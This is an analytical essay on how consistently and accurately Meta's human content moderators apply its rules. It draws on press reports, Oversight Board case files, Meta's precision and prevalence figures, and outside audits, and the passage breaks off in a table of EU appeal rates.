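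Facebook also circulated guidance that was wrong. The New York Times found that Facebook had not updated its file on the Balkans since 2016, and that the file described the Bosnian war criminal Ratko Mladic as a fugitive, although he had been arrested in 2011. In slides on Myanmar, Facebook told moderators not to remove posts supporting Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group it had banned. Facebook replied that it had begun removing such posts as soon as it banned the group in April 2018, but admitted that one outdated training deck had remained in circulation. Meta made a similar mistake in the January 2025 material. A demeaning remark about a 17-year-old transgender girl was marked "Allow" in a training example, but Meta told The Intercept that it had meant to mark the remark as prohibited. Moderators who followed the example would all have made the same wrong decision.

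Meta publicly announced changes to its speech policies on a Tuesday in 2025. Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* reported that on that Thursday, staff and contractors began to learn what the changes meant in practice.

### Language and time

Language is another source of disagreement. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta translate its internal guidance into Modern Standard Arabic, partly to help moderators recognise exceptions to the rules. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* records the company's response as "no further action". A translation would not solve the problem of dialect. Internal documents quoted in MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) described moderators for the Middle East as mostly Moroccan and often confused by Arabic's 30 or so dialects.

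Some moderators also said they relied on Google Translate. Facebook denied that it expected this and said it hired reviewers for their language skills and knowledge of local culture. Translation can affect the decision even when the reader knows the rules. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, by Lien and Vishwanath, reports a survey in which people who read Mandarin posts in machine translation judged their harmfulness differently from people who read the originals. One moderator told The New York Times about an office rule to approve any post that nobody present could read. Facebook said this would break its own rules, and Osofsky attributed any corner-cutting to middle managers at the outsourcing companies.

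Moderators' accounts of their pace vary widely. The Guardian's sources often had ten seconds to make a decision. Moderators who spoke to The New York Times had eight to ten seconds per post, and longer for videos, and felt pressure to get through about a thousand items a day. Newton describes a moderator who spent less than 30 seconds on each item and reviewed up to 400 a day. Sarah Katz, a former contractor who worked on spam, said she reviewed about 8,000 posts a day (Kent, Sottile and Newcomb, *Monitoring fake news was never a priority, says ex-Facebook worker*).

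Differences between queues probably explain much of the range, since spam is quicker to judge than hate speech. The figures may also describe easy posts better than hard ones. A thousand posts at ten seconds each would take less than three hours, so a moderator who reviewed that many in a full shift must have spent much longer on some of them.

The dispute over quotas is partly about what counts as a quota. Facebook said that its moderators had none and that their pay did not depend on how many posts they reviewed. The New York Times contradicted the claim about pay, reporting that some moderators' pay depended partly on speed. Newton found no formal quota in Phoenix, but managers tracked each moderator's output and asked for an explanation when it fell into the 200s, which gave moderators a reason to hurry. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reported allegations of punishing targets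 at a site in Ghana where the outsourcing company Teleperformance moderates for Meta.

### The accuracy score and what it rewards

Facebook's main check on this variation was an audit. In 2017, Monika Bickert, its head of policy, said the company audited every moderator's work each week to make sure they followed the rules consistently.

Newton reports that a moderator in Phoenix made about 1,500 decisions a week, and that Facebook selected 50 or 60 of them at random for audit. A second Cognizant employee, known as a QA (for quality assurance), judged each of those posts again, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of the QA's decisions. The result was an accuracy score, with a target of 95%. Removing the right post under the wrong policy counted as an error.

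The site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. A moderator who spoke to Vice in 2018 said the threshold was 98%. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, summarising a later investigation by Newton, reports the same target for a site in Tampa that scored 92%.

A sample of 50 is too small to judge one moderator reliably. To meet a 95% target, a moderator can make at most two errors in 50, because a third lowers the score to 94%. Someone whose true accuracy is exactly 95% would miss the target by chance in about 46% of weeks. Someone at 92%, the site's average when Newton was writing, would still pass in about 23% of weeks. Pooling several weeks would be fairer, but moderators said they could lose their jobs over a few errors in a week.

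Moderators could dispute a mark, which they called "getting the point back". If a QA marks four of a moderator's 50 decisions as wrong, the moderator's score is 92%. Winning back two of them raises it to 96%, though the moderator is no better at applying the rules. With their jobs at stake, moderators had good reason to appeal every error. Cognizant later required them to get approval from an in-house policy expert before appealing. Some moderators also pressured QAs in person, against the site's rules. One former QA said moderators had waited in the car park and threatened violence over disputed marks.

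This system rewards moderators for predicting the auditor's answer. That can work if the auditors all interpret the rules as the policy team does, because moderators who predict the auditor's answer will then also apply the rules correctly, and the audit brings thousands of people towards one interpretation. Facebook's checks on the QAs served this purpose. But a QA at the same site may have learned the same local rules as the moderator. If both used the invented test for choking pictures, they would agree, and the score would count their shared error as accuracy. One Phoenix moderator told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

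The score also can't separate the moderator's mistakes from the auditor's. A score of 92% could mean that the moderator is right 92% of the time and the auditor is always right. It could also mean that each is right 96% of the time and their mistakes are independent, since they would then agree on about 92% of yes-or-no decisions (0.96² + 0.04²).

Hate speech makes prediction especially difficult, because several reasons for removal can fit the same post. A moderator whom Vice calls Marcus said that colleagues could spend days arguing over which one to choose for a single antisemitic comment. Facebook gave more hate speech to moderators who performed well but scored them on the same scale as everyone else. The best moderators could end up with lower scores because their queues were harder.

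Marcus also said scoring changed how moderators read posts. Trainers told them to consider a post as a whole, but the safest way to match the auditor was to rely on the most clearly defined lines in the rules. That habit should increase agreement, but it should also lead moderators to miss the same posts, those whose meaning is clear from the whole but that cross none of those lines.

An auditor could learn more from a moderator's reasoning than from the decision alone. Moderators pick a policy from a menu but, as the Oversight Board later found, do not record their reasons. When an auditor marks a removal as wrong, there is no record of whether the moderator misread the post, forgot an exception or followed outdated instructions.

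## Oversight Board case files: the same post reviewed again and again

Outsiders learned only the scores from Facebook's audits. For a small number of posts, the Oversight Board publishes successive moderators' decisions in order, which is more useful for studying disagreement.

The Board consists of outside experts who rule on Meta's decisions to keep or remove posts. Users can appeal to it after losing an appeal within Meta, whether Meta removed their post or left up one they reported. A panel of five members prepares each full decision, and a majority of the Board approves it. Meta must obey the ruling on the post. It must also respond to the Board's recommendations, but it may reject them.

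A case file follows one post, unlike the Board's opinion on cross-check, which examined a whole programme. The Board sends Meta written questions, and the answers can show how many people reviewed the post, what prompted each review and which languages the reviewers spoke.

### Five Arabic speakers and one Instagram post

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) contains the clearest record of moderators disagreeing. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted several pictures in a single post, each showing an Arabic word used to insult effeminate men. The author wrote in the caption that they had been abused with one of the words, did not "condone or encourage" their use, and hoped to reclaim them. Meta banned slurs as hate speech but allowed people to use them in an empowering way, or to quote them to condemn them or raise awareness.

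Five moderators reviewed the post, all of them fluent in Arabic:

| Review | What prompted it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report for nudity or sexual activity | No action |
| 2 | Report for sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | Author's appeal | Restored |
| 4 | Report for hate speech | Removed |
| 5 | Author's second appeal | Removal upheld |
| Escalation | Meta employee noticed the removal | Restored |

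Two of the five moderators left the post up and three removed it. Only four of the ten possible pairs of moderators therefore agree (one pair that left it up and three that removed it), which is the minimum for five yes-or-no decisions.

The first review may not belong in the count, because the moderator was answering a report about nudity and may not have considered hate speech. Without it, three of the remaining six pairs agree. But the second moderator was answering a report about solicitation and still removed the post as hate speech, so moderators could look beyond the reported violation.

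A majority vote would have given the wrong answer, because three of the five moderators removed the post and both Meta and the Board later called the removal an error. The order of events also mattered, since the post was back on Instagram after the third review and might have stayed there if nobody had reported it again. The author told the Board that homophobic trolls mass-reported the account's posts.

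The final reversal also depended partly on chance. Meta restored the post only because an employee noticed it was gone and filled in an internal form. The Board pointed out that employees are less likely to see posts that are not in English or come from groups with few members on Meta's staff.

### Why Meta could not explain the errors

When the Board asked why moderators had removed the post, Meta replied that it "did not speculate", because its reviewers do not document their reasons. Meta could identify the pictures that had prompted the removals, but could not say why the moderators had failed to apply an exception.

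The three removals have several possible explanations. The moderators may have looked at the pictures and skipped the caption. They may have read the caption and thought the exception did not cover it, or they may have automatically removed any post containing a word on the slur list. The moderator who restored the post may have applied the exception correctly, or may not have known that one of the words was a slur. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, such as a change to the review screen, a clearer exception or better routing of posts by dialect. Without a record of the moderators' reasons, Meta could not tell which explanation was right or whether the three who removed the post had made the same mistake.

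Dialect may have contributed. Meta keeps separate slur lists for different "markets", its term for combinations of countries and languages or dialects. This post fell under both the Arabic and Maghreb lists. After the Board took the case, Meta removed one of the words from the Arabic list but kept it on the Maghreb list. The word was evidently more offensive in some regions than in others, even though the moderators for all of them were fluent in Arabic.

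Meta also has a tie-breaking rule for slurs. If context is lacking and no permitted use is apparent, the company errs towards treating the post as a violation. A moderator unsure about the exception would therefore have had a reason to remove the post, which might explain why all the errors were wrongful removals.

The Board also suspected that the English-only guidance contributed to the disagreement, arguing that documents built around American English may not fit Arabic. Meta defended its refusal to translate them by saying that its guidance changes constantly and that translations would lag behind or introduce unreliable interpretations. The five moderators split three to two even though they all worked from the same English text. The case can't settle whether an Arabic version would have done better, because no comparable group of moderators had one.

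### Forty decisions with the same answer

A month after the Arabic post appeared, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's cartoon "The Pied Piper", in which rats take over the city of Knin until a piper leads them into a tractor and they disappear for ever. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb territory until Croatian forces retook it in 1995, and some of the Serbs who fled left on tractors. The cartoon never mentions Serbs, but the song, the place names and the tractor made the target obvious to people who knew the history.

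According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022), users reported the video 397 times, including 362 times for hate speech. By Meta's count, Croatian-speaking moderators reviewed it about 40 times. They decided each time that it broke no rule, and none of them escalated it. (The Board writes of about 40 moderators, but there may have been fewer if some reviewed the video more than once.) Software automatically rejected other reports, as it does once reviewers have cleared a post a certain number of times.

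Meta's policy team changed its mind twice. When the Board shortlisted the case, Meta still stood by the decision to leave the video up. In late January 2022, after the Board had chosen the case for full review, the team decided that the video violated the spirit of the hate speech policy but not its letter, and removed it. Then, while drafting its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the video had violated the letter of the policy and that every earlier review had been wrong.

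The reason the moderators agreed is clearer here than in the Arabic case. Meta instructs its reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, to avoid subjectivity and keep enforcement consistent. Its internal guidance banned comparisons between protected groups and vermin. The Board inferred that the reviewers left the video up because they looked for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats and found none.

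The instruction produced consistent decisions, but by Meta's final reading all 40 were wrong. The moderators are hard to blame, because in January the policy team had also read the letter of the rule as covering only explicit references. An auditor who used the policy team's answer as the standard that month would have found no error in the moderators' reading of the text. The Board thought the wording had never required an explicit reference, but it conceded that the policy was not clear that implied ones counted.

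The unanimity is partly a selection effect, because the run of reviews would probably have ended if any moderator had removed the video. But the length of the run is still informative. If each reviewer had had an independent 10% chance of removing the video, it would have survived 40 reviews only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰).

A shorter series of reviews took place in Brazil in January 2023, when users reported a post under the rule against calls for forcible entry into high-risk locations. According to the Oversight Board, four users reported it seven times over two days, and seven different reviewers found no violation. Rioters stormed government buildings in Brasília on 8 January, and Meta later accepted that leaving the post up had been a mistake.

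Meta partly accepted the Board's advice on Knin. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, it agreed to clarify its rules on implicit hate speech, but said it would remove such posts only after escalation and only if it could reasonably understand the user's intent. One of its examples was a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally captioned "wow", which could express admiration or horror. When Meta can't tell whether a post is hate speech, it leaves the post up.

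This is the reverse of its tie-breaking rule for slurs. Either default should increase agreement, because unsure moderators will all lean the same way. Their mistakes will also lean the same way, with the slur rule leading them to remove reclaimed slurs and this one leading them to leave up coded attacks.

Under the approach clarified in the response, first-line moderators should have escalated the cartoon, so the 40 reviewers' main failure was that none of them did. Meta encouraged reviewers to escalate when in doubt, and to escalate "trending" content, but gave them no clear threshold for what was trending. The Board suggested that the automatic rejections may also have kept reviewers from noticing how often users were reporting the video. Escalation also depends on moderators recognising a hard case, and a shared misreading can leave them sure that the post breaks no rule.

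### One mistake, copied by software

When software repeats a single decision, it can affect many more posts than a misreading can. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing that resembled the crest of Colombia's national police but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. A Facebook user posted it in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in one of its Media Matching Service banks.

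A bank is a list of known images. Meta converts each image into a hash, a string of data that lets software recognise copies and remove them from new and old posts. In this case a reviewer had mistakenly added the drawing to a bank for criminal organisations. Users appealed against 215 of the resulting removals, and reviewers upheld 210 of those appeals, or 98%.

The appeals were in effect an unplanned test of whether moderators agree about one image. If each appeal produced one decision, two decisions picked at random would match about 95% of the time. This figure should be treated with some caution because the captions may have differed, the same person may have handled several appeals, and Meta can use its banks to show guidance to the people who review matching images. The moderators mostly reached the right answer, but five appeals failed over an image that almost everyone else got back.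 The user in the Board's case apparently made one of those five appeals. The reviewer dropped the original ground for removal and upheld the removal under the policy on violence and incitement, which Meta later said was also wrong.

To guard against bad entries, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image was added to this type of bank. If each had erred independently at the 2.3% rate of the later appeals, both would have been wrong about once in 1,850 attempts, which will sometimes happen across many images. Or both may have made the same mistake, such as taking the altered crest for a gang's emblem. The Board does not explain either reviewer's reasoning.

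The successful appeals restored individual posts, but the drawing stayed in the bank. The appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the user's post was removed, yet nobody had taken the drawing out when the Board raised the case a month later. Until then, the software treated every copy alike, and the main sign of an error was that moderators were reversing its removals.

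Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a cluster of matching images after a small number of successful appeals so that staff can review it again. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt it. The company refused to publish error rates for its image-matching banks, arguing that figures for one component would give an incomplete picture of a larger system. It had also barred the Board from publishing how many copies of the cartoon Meta had removed.

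### Reading one page of a poem

In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel of eight text images, shortly before protests against President Javier Milei's government. The poem attacks the government and the apathy of people unaffected by its policies. The second image lists kinds of people the reader is not, using one slur for gay men and one for trans women.

The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes how Meta handled the post. Software detected the second of its eight images and sent it to a moderator, who could not see the other seven. The moderator removed that image for hateful conduct, and a second reviewer upheld the decision on appeal. Meta's policy experts restored the image after reading the whole poem.

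The two reviewers agreed, but their agreement carried little information. The Board considered it "virtually impossible" to recognise the permitted use from one image, so showing that image to more reviewers would probably have produced more removals, however careful they were.

Reviewers might have made the wrong decision even if they had seen the whole poem. Meta does not ask first-line reviewers to infer intent, though they may consider it when it is "clear on the face of the content". Meta's example was a post in which the author writes "I denounce the use of" a slur. The poem is less direct, and even the experts read it somewhat differently. Meta thought it used the slurs to condemn the government's rhetoric, while the Board stressed that it also condemned people's indifference. The Board concluded that either the hidden images or the limits on judging intent would have been enough to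 cause the wrong decision.

Meta defends the limits by arguing that guessing at intent "invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". Early Facebook moderators who used their own judgment often disagreed, which gives that argument some support. The Arabic case can be used for or against it, because the moderators disagreed even though the post's author had stated an intent plainly and they did not need to guess.

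Meta said in *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025) that it was assessing whether to show reviewers the full carousel, but that longer reviews could create backlogs. It might therefore offer the extra context only to certain specialised teams. The Board had suggested letting reviewers open the rest of a post when they think it necessary. That would save time on easy images, but a moderator who sees only two listed slurs may not suspect that the next image changes their meaning.

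The Advocate reports on a 2026 case in which, according to the Board, reviewers again focused on one image in a carousel instead of considering the wider context.

### Exceptions that only specialists may apply

In the Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026), escalation failed to correct a mistake of this kind. An Indian news organisation had posted a video in which a woman on a bus films a man trying to grope her and confronts him. The caption praised her and called attention to women's safety.

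Meta bans images of non-consensual sexual touching but allows them in posts that raise awareness if the victim is unidentifiable, there is no nudity and the context is not "sensational". Human reviewers assessed the video three times and found a violation each time, and policy specialists agreed. Meta told the Board that an internal reviewer with regional expertise had also concluded that the video did not meet the exception's contextual conditions. After the Board took the case, Meta admitted in *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) that the removal was an error.

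First-line moderators could not have applied this exception, since Meta reserves it for escalation. They could only recognise that it might apply and send the video on. The specialists' error is more revealing because they had the necessary discretion but still had to guess what "sensational context" meant. Meta had not defined it publicly or in its internal guidance. It is unclear what changed between the specialists' decision and Meta's reversal, other than the Board's interest in the case.

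The second post in that decision came from Brazil, where a woman on a bus had filmed a man holding his clothed genitals. Moderators removed the video under a rule against "creepshots", secretly taken sexualised images, and a reviewer rejected the author's appeal. The public rule applies when the person sharing the image intends to mock, sexualise or identify its subject. Under Meta's internal guidance, a video of public masturbation violates the rule if it does any of those things, even when the author is condemning the act.

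The Board found that the video did none of them, but also wrote that the internal guidance left removal as the only possible outcome. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless one concerns the author's intent and the other the post's effect. The video showed the man's profile, and the post gave the bus route and the stop where he got off. A moderator could reasonably have thought the post identified him, whatever its author intended. If so, the moderators followed the internal guidance correctly and the inconsistency was between Meta's two documents.

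Posts with graphic violence raise a similar difficulty. The policy's introduction allows room for raising awareness, but the Oversight Board notes in *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) that the specific rules contain no such exception. The Board had asked Meta to add one, but Meta chose to keep removing this content by default and to consider the context only on escalation. The Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) concerns two Instagram users who posted footage of dead and badly injured people in a hospital and a morgue after the crackdown on protests that January. Meta removed both videos and restored them behind warning screens once the Board asked about them, but by then the videos had lost much of their value to relatives looking for the dead.

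The Board presents these as failures to protect awareness-raising, but Meta's explanations often concern more literal tests. Meta restored one video of burn victims in Mexico because it showed no redness or blistering, and another because the picture darkened before the injuries became visible. It restored a Brazilian teacher's video of peeling skin because it showed only surface flesh. For the Iranian videos, it cited both the captions and the medical setting. Some of the errors were therefore in applying observable criteria, where moderators should agree most. These short decisions don't give the sequence of reviews, so we can't tell whether moderators disagreed or whether software made the first removal.

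### Causes, remedies and another opinion

The cases differ in how much a further first-line review could have helped:

| Case | Human decisions before the Board stepped in | Probable cause | Value of another first-line review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic words | Two left it up, three removed it, then escalation restored it | Exception for reclaimed or quoted slurs; perhaps dialect or English guidance | Uncertain, because reviewers were split |
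| Knin cartoon | About 40 left it up | Implied target under a literal instruction | Very low |
| Colombian drawing | Banked by mistake; 210 of 215 appeals succeeded | Bad entry that software copied | High for one post, none for the bank |
| Argentine poem | Two removed one image | Hidden context and limits on judging intent | Very low |
| Indian bus video | Three reviews and specialists found a violation | Undefined term in an exception reserved for specialists | Very low |
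| Brazilian bus video | Removed, then upheld on appeal | Internal guidance stricter than the public rule | Low |

English-only guidance is the least certain of these causes because no case isolates its effect. The evidence for hidden context is much stronger. Meta's experts reversed the Argentine decision after reading the full poem, although they also had more freedom to interpret it.

Meta has changed some of its guidance in response to the Board. In its progress report for the second half of 2025, Meta said it had given reviewers further training on accusations of blasphemy, with regional examples and a final assessment, as the Board had asked after a case in Pakistan. Meta had also finished internal instructions for telling first-line reviewers which content to escalate during a crisis. It was still working on examples of posts that support a hateful ideology without naming it, a difficulty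 similar to the one in the Knin case.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company has committed to implementing or exploring 80% of 326 recommendations. This is a generous measure of change because it includes proposals that Meta is only exploring and may never adopt, such as the one on carousels. Completed recommendations are also weak evidence of improvement. The Board asked only for documents proving that the blasphemy training had taken place, which do not show that moderators now make more consistent decisions.

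### What the Board's choice of cases can distort

The Oversight Board can't hear every appeal. It gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to its *Potential State-Backed Influence Campaigns Under Scrutiny in Iran Case*. Ordinary spam and obvious nudity rarely qualify. Summary decisions are even more selective because, as the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains, they cover only cases in which Meta reversed its original decision after the Board selected them. Each therefore contains an admitted error, so the share of mistakes among the Board's cases does not indicate how often moderators are wrong.

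The Board's selection of cases affects scattered decisions and unanimous errors differently. Suppose moderators are right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes. If five of them review each post, three or more will be wrong on about one post in 860, or more than 1,100 in a million. The Board could find a striking example among these, like the case about Arabic words, even if most moderators applied the rule well. That file alone therefore does not prove that the exception for reclaimed slurs was unusually confusing.

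Independent mistakes can't explain the Knin file in the same way. At a 5% error rate, 40 wrong decisions in a row would essentially never occur, even among all the posts Meta has ever reviewed. Something about that video must have led nearly every reviewer to the same answer, and the Board's choice of cases could not have created that pattern. This one well-documented file therefore shows that reviewers can share an error on this scale, but not how many other posts are affected.

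## What platforms' own figures and commissioned audits show

The Oversight Board chooses its cases, and journalists hear mostly from people who think a platform made a mistake. A platform can avoid this selection bias because it holds every decision its moderators make and can check a random sample. It is therefore in the best position to find out how often moderators are wrong and how often they disagree. But most published figures combine moderators' decisions with those of software. Their accuracy also depends on whether the annotators who label the samples apply the same difficult rules correctly.

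### Meta's error rates since 2018

In a November 2018 note on moderation, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials, Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. He attributed the vast majority of Facebook's mistakes to how the finer points of its policies were applied, not to disagreement about what the policies should be. The teams reviewed more than two million items a day, so a 10% error rate across all of them would have meant about 200,000 wrong decisions a day.

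When Meta announced looser speech rules in January 2025, it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. That December, it published its first figures for precision, the share of removals that are correct, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The latest figures are in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Period | Meta's figure | What it covers |
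|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | More than 1 in 10 wrong, depending on content type | Decisions by review teams |
| January 2025 | 1 or 2 in 10 may be wrong | Removals by moderators and software |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | Removals by moderators and software |
| End of first half of 2026 | Precision around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Removals by moderators and software |

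An error rate above 10% in 2018 and a precision of 91% in 2026 do not show whether moderators got better, got worse or stayed the same. Zuckerberg's figure covered all the review teams' decisions, which would include posts they wrongly left up. The later figures exclude those posts. Precision also depends on what share of the posts in the queue break the rules.

The later figures may also have little to do with moderators. Software made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). If that share is similar worldwide and overall precision is 91%, software precision of 90% would put the moderators' precision at about 95%, while software precision of 95% would put it at only about 74%.

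The same problem affects the figure of a million mistakes a day in the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*. The figure applies a hypothetical 99% accuracy rate to 100 million daily enforcement attempts. Those attempts are about fifty times the number of items that Facebook's review teams handled each day in 2018, so software must have made most of them. The Board had also asked Meta to compare error rates under cross-check with those of ordinary enforcement, which would have shown whether the extra reviews were worthwhile, but Meta gave no sign that it tracked the difference.

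Meta prefers to cite a much smaller number, saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in the third quarter of 2025. The percentage is so low because the total includes all the posts that nobody considered removing. Social Media Today objected that a platform that removes less will naturally make fewer mistakes. Removing less does reduce the number of mistakes, but it does not automatically improve precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision can rise if a platform stops removing borderline posts, but moderators would then look more accurate only because they no longer acted on the posts they found hardest.

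For the last quarter of 2025, Meta reported a stable rate of mistakes, except that a bug raised wrongful removals by over 100% during "a very brief period" of unstated length. If one removal in ten is normally wrong and the number of wrongful removals doubled for one week, the share of removals that were correct would have fallen from 90% to about 82% that week, but only to about 89% over the whole quarter. An increase caused by a software bug is not evidence about moderators.

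### How Meta checks its removals

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company has annotators relabel samples of removed content to estimate the share that really broke the rules. (The worked example describes 98–99% of removals as "incorrectly" identified, which must be an error for "correctly".) Meta gives the estimate as a range to allow for chance in the sampling. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not correct any mistakes the annotators made.

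Meta acknowledges that annotators make mistakes and says that two people "may" label the same item, with a third deciding if they disagree. For an older measure, however, its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes at least two people labelling every sample.

If each annotator is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the first two are both wrong on 1% of items (0.1 × 0.1). They disagree on 18%, and the tiebreaker is wrong on a tenth of those, which adds 1.8%. The final error rate is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single annotator. But if all the annotators make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so no item reaches the tiebreaker and the error rate stays at 10%.

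The truth is probably somewhere in between. In the middle row of the table below, every annotator misreads the same 5% of items and makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to be wrong on 10% of all items.

| Annotators' mistakes | First two disagree | Final label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 18% | 2.8% |
| Half shared | about 9.5% | about 5.8% |
| All shared | 0% | 10% |

Even independent mistakes distort measured precision. Suppose 95% of removals are truly correct. A single annotator who misjudges 10% of both correct and incorrect removals will mark only 86% as correct, because there are many more correct removals to misjudge. Adding a second annotator and a tiebreaker with the same error rate would raise the figure to about 92.5%. Meta could therefore raise its measured precision by more than six points just by checking its samples more carefully. Meta doesn't say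 how many samples get a second look, so it's hard to know how much of Instagram's rise from above 87% to about 92% reflects more accurate removals.

When annotators make the same mistake as moderators, the error counts as a correct decision, as it does in Facebook's audits of individual moderators. Measured precision will then be too high, and adding annotators with the same training will not reveal the problem.

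### When retraining changed the results

This dependence was clear at Meta in 2025. Besides precision, Meta publishes prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The estimate is based on a sample of views that annotators label.

In the third quarter, Meta reported a higher prevalence of nudity and graphic violence on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. It gave the same explanation the next quarter, when the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, though users may not have been seeing more of it.

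Violations are so rare that small changes in labelling have large effects on the measured rate. Using the midpoint of each range, the increase on Instagram is about 35 more violations per 100,000 views. Annotators could label 99.9% of views the same way as before and still produce that increase.

Meta presents the retraining as an improvement, and it may well have been one. If so, the earlier annotators had shared a tendency to miss violations, and having two or three of them label each item had not corrected it. Retraining could also affect precision. If the people who check removals also learned to read the nudity rule more strictly, they would approve more removals, and Meta would appear to make fewer mistakes.

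The results for the first half of 2026 are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to help measure prevalence, so both the amount of nudity and the way Meta measured it may have changed.

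Meta could separate the two effects by having the old and new annotators, or the annotators and the AI, label the same set of posts. That would also show how much training alone changes the way people interpret an unchanged rule. Meta may have run such a comparison, but it reports only the change in prevalence.

### What outside reviewers examined

Facebook has paid several outside groups to examine its moderation or its figures. The Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of seven academics, conducted the earliest review of the figures, assessing whether Facebook's published metrics were accurate and meaningful. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) notes that the members received a fixed fee before they began, so their pay did not depend on their conclusions.

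According to Facebook's own summary (Plumb, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*), the group found the company's method of auditing reviewers' accuracy well designed "if executed as described". Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) explains that the company had not set the group up to audit its labelling. Members could question engineers and see confidential breakdowns, but they had no access to user data and did not check the underlying labels. They could therefore judge the design of the audit, but not whether the reviewers were accurate or reliable.

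The group's first recommendation was that Facebook publish accuracy rates. Facebook replied that accuracy was hard to define because some content is "ambiguous", meaning that reasonable people might disagree about whether it breaks the rules. This is a fair objection to a single accuracy figure, but it is a reason to publish how often two moderators agree on the same post, too. Facebook could measure that without knowing the right answer, and posts on which moderators often disagreed would be good candidates for the ambiguous category.

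The group also suggested comparing moderators' decisions with users' readings of the community standards. Facebook declined to use this as a measure because its research suggested that users often did not know or understand the rules. In 2022 the company again promised to report on the accuracy of its decisions (Sarang, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*). It published the precision figures more than three years later, and they cover only removals.

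Laura Murphy, a civil liberties advocate, led a civil rights audit of Facebook with a team from a law firm, and they watched moderators review posts. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy, 2019) describes an investigation into posts that moderators had removed as hate speech and Facebook had later restored. Some users had posted hateful pictures with captions condemning them, but the review tool did not always show the caption next to the picture. Facebook promised to make the context more prominent and to add a prompt about the exception for condemnation. Two years later, moderators removed the Instagram post about Arabic slurs, whose caption also explained its purpose, so the problem may have persisted.

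Facebook was also testing a change in the order of review. Moderators normally decided first whether to remove a post and then answered questions about the reason. In the test, they answered questions about the content first, and the answers led to a decision. This might prevent moderators from choosing an outcome and then looking for a rule to justify it. Moderators said the new process was easier, but Murphy's report gives no accuracy results. Facebook promised to adopt the method for hate speech if the full test showed a substantial improvement.

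The change could be useful even if accuracy stayed the same. When two moderators disagreed, their answers would show, for instance, whether they had identified different targets or whether only one had noticed that the author was condemning the slur. Meta lacked this information when the Oversight Board asked about the five Arabic-speaking reviewers.

Murphy's team recommended that Facebook drop its exception for humour because nobody could define humour precisely enough for moderators to apply it consistently. But the team also thought that Facebook's wish for consistent decisions, combined with its size, had made its rules less able to account for nuance. Dropping the exception would probably increase agreement among moderators, but it would also mean removing some harmless jokes. Another option was to let some moderators specialise in hate speech. Facebook said early results suggested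 that this improved accuracy, but it gave no figures.

The accounting firm EY carried out the most formal review, which covered Facebook's and Instagram's figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY inspected records, repeated calculations and concluded that Meta had stated the figures fairly "in all material respects". In its report, which Meta published in May 2022, EY expressly gave no opinion on how Meta identified or labelled content that broke the rules. EY also did not examine the appendix in which Meta describes using two annotators and a tiebreaker.

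EY's work is good evidence that Meta added up its labels correctly. In a list of the controls EY assessed, Meta says it calculates its metrics at least twice and investigates any difference above 0.1%. But if annotators misread a rule, both calculations will use the same wrong labels and still match.

### Appeals in the European Union

Appeals come closer to showing disagreement because they produce a second decision on the same post. The number of restored posts alone is not enough to measure it, because that number includes posts restored without an appeal. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook restored 54.1 million items that it had removed as spam but received only about 21,600 appeals over spam, so it must have restored nearly all of those items without an appeal.

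The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has produced more useful data. It requires platforms to let users appeal and to publish the results. For the first half of 2025, Meta reports about 2.25 million appeals against removals of ordinary Facebook posts in the EU, and 786,000 posts restored after an appeal, or 35%. The rate varies greatly by policy. (The rates below are approximate because some restorations relate to appeals from an earlier period.)

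| Reason for removal | Removals made by software | Restorations as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
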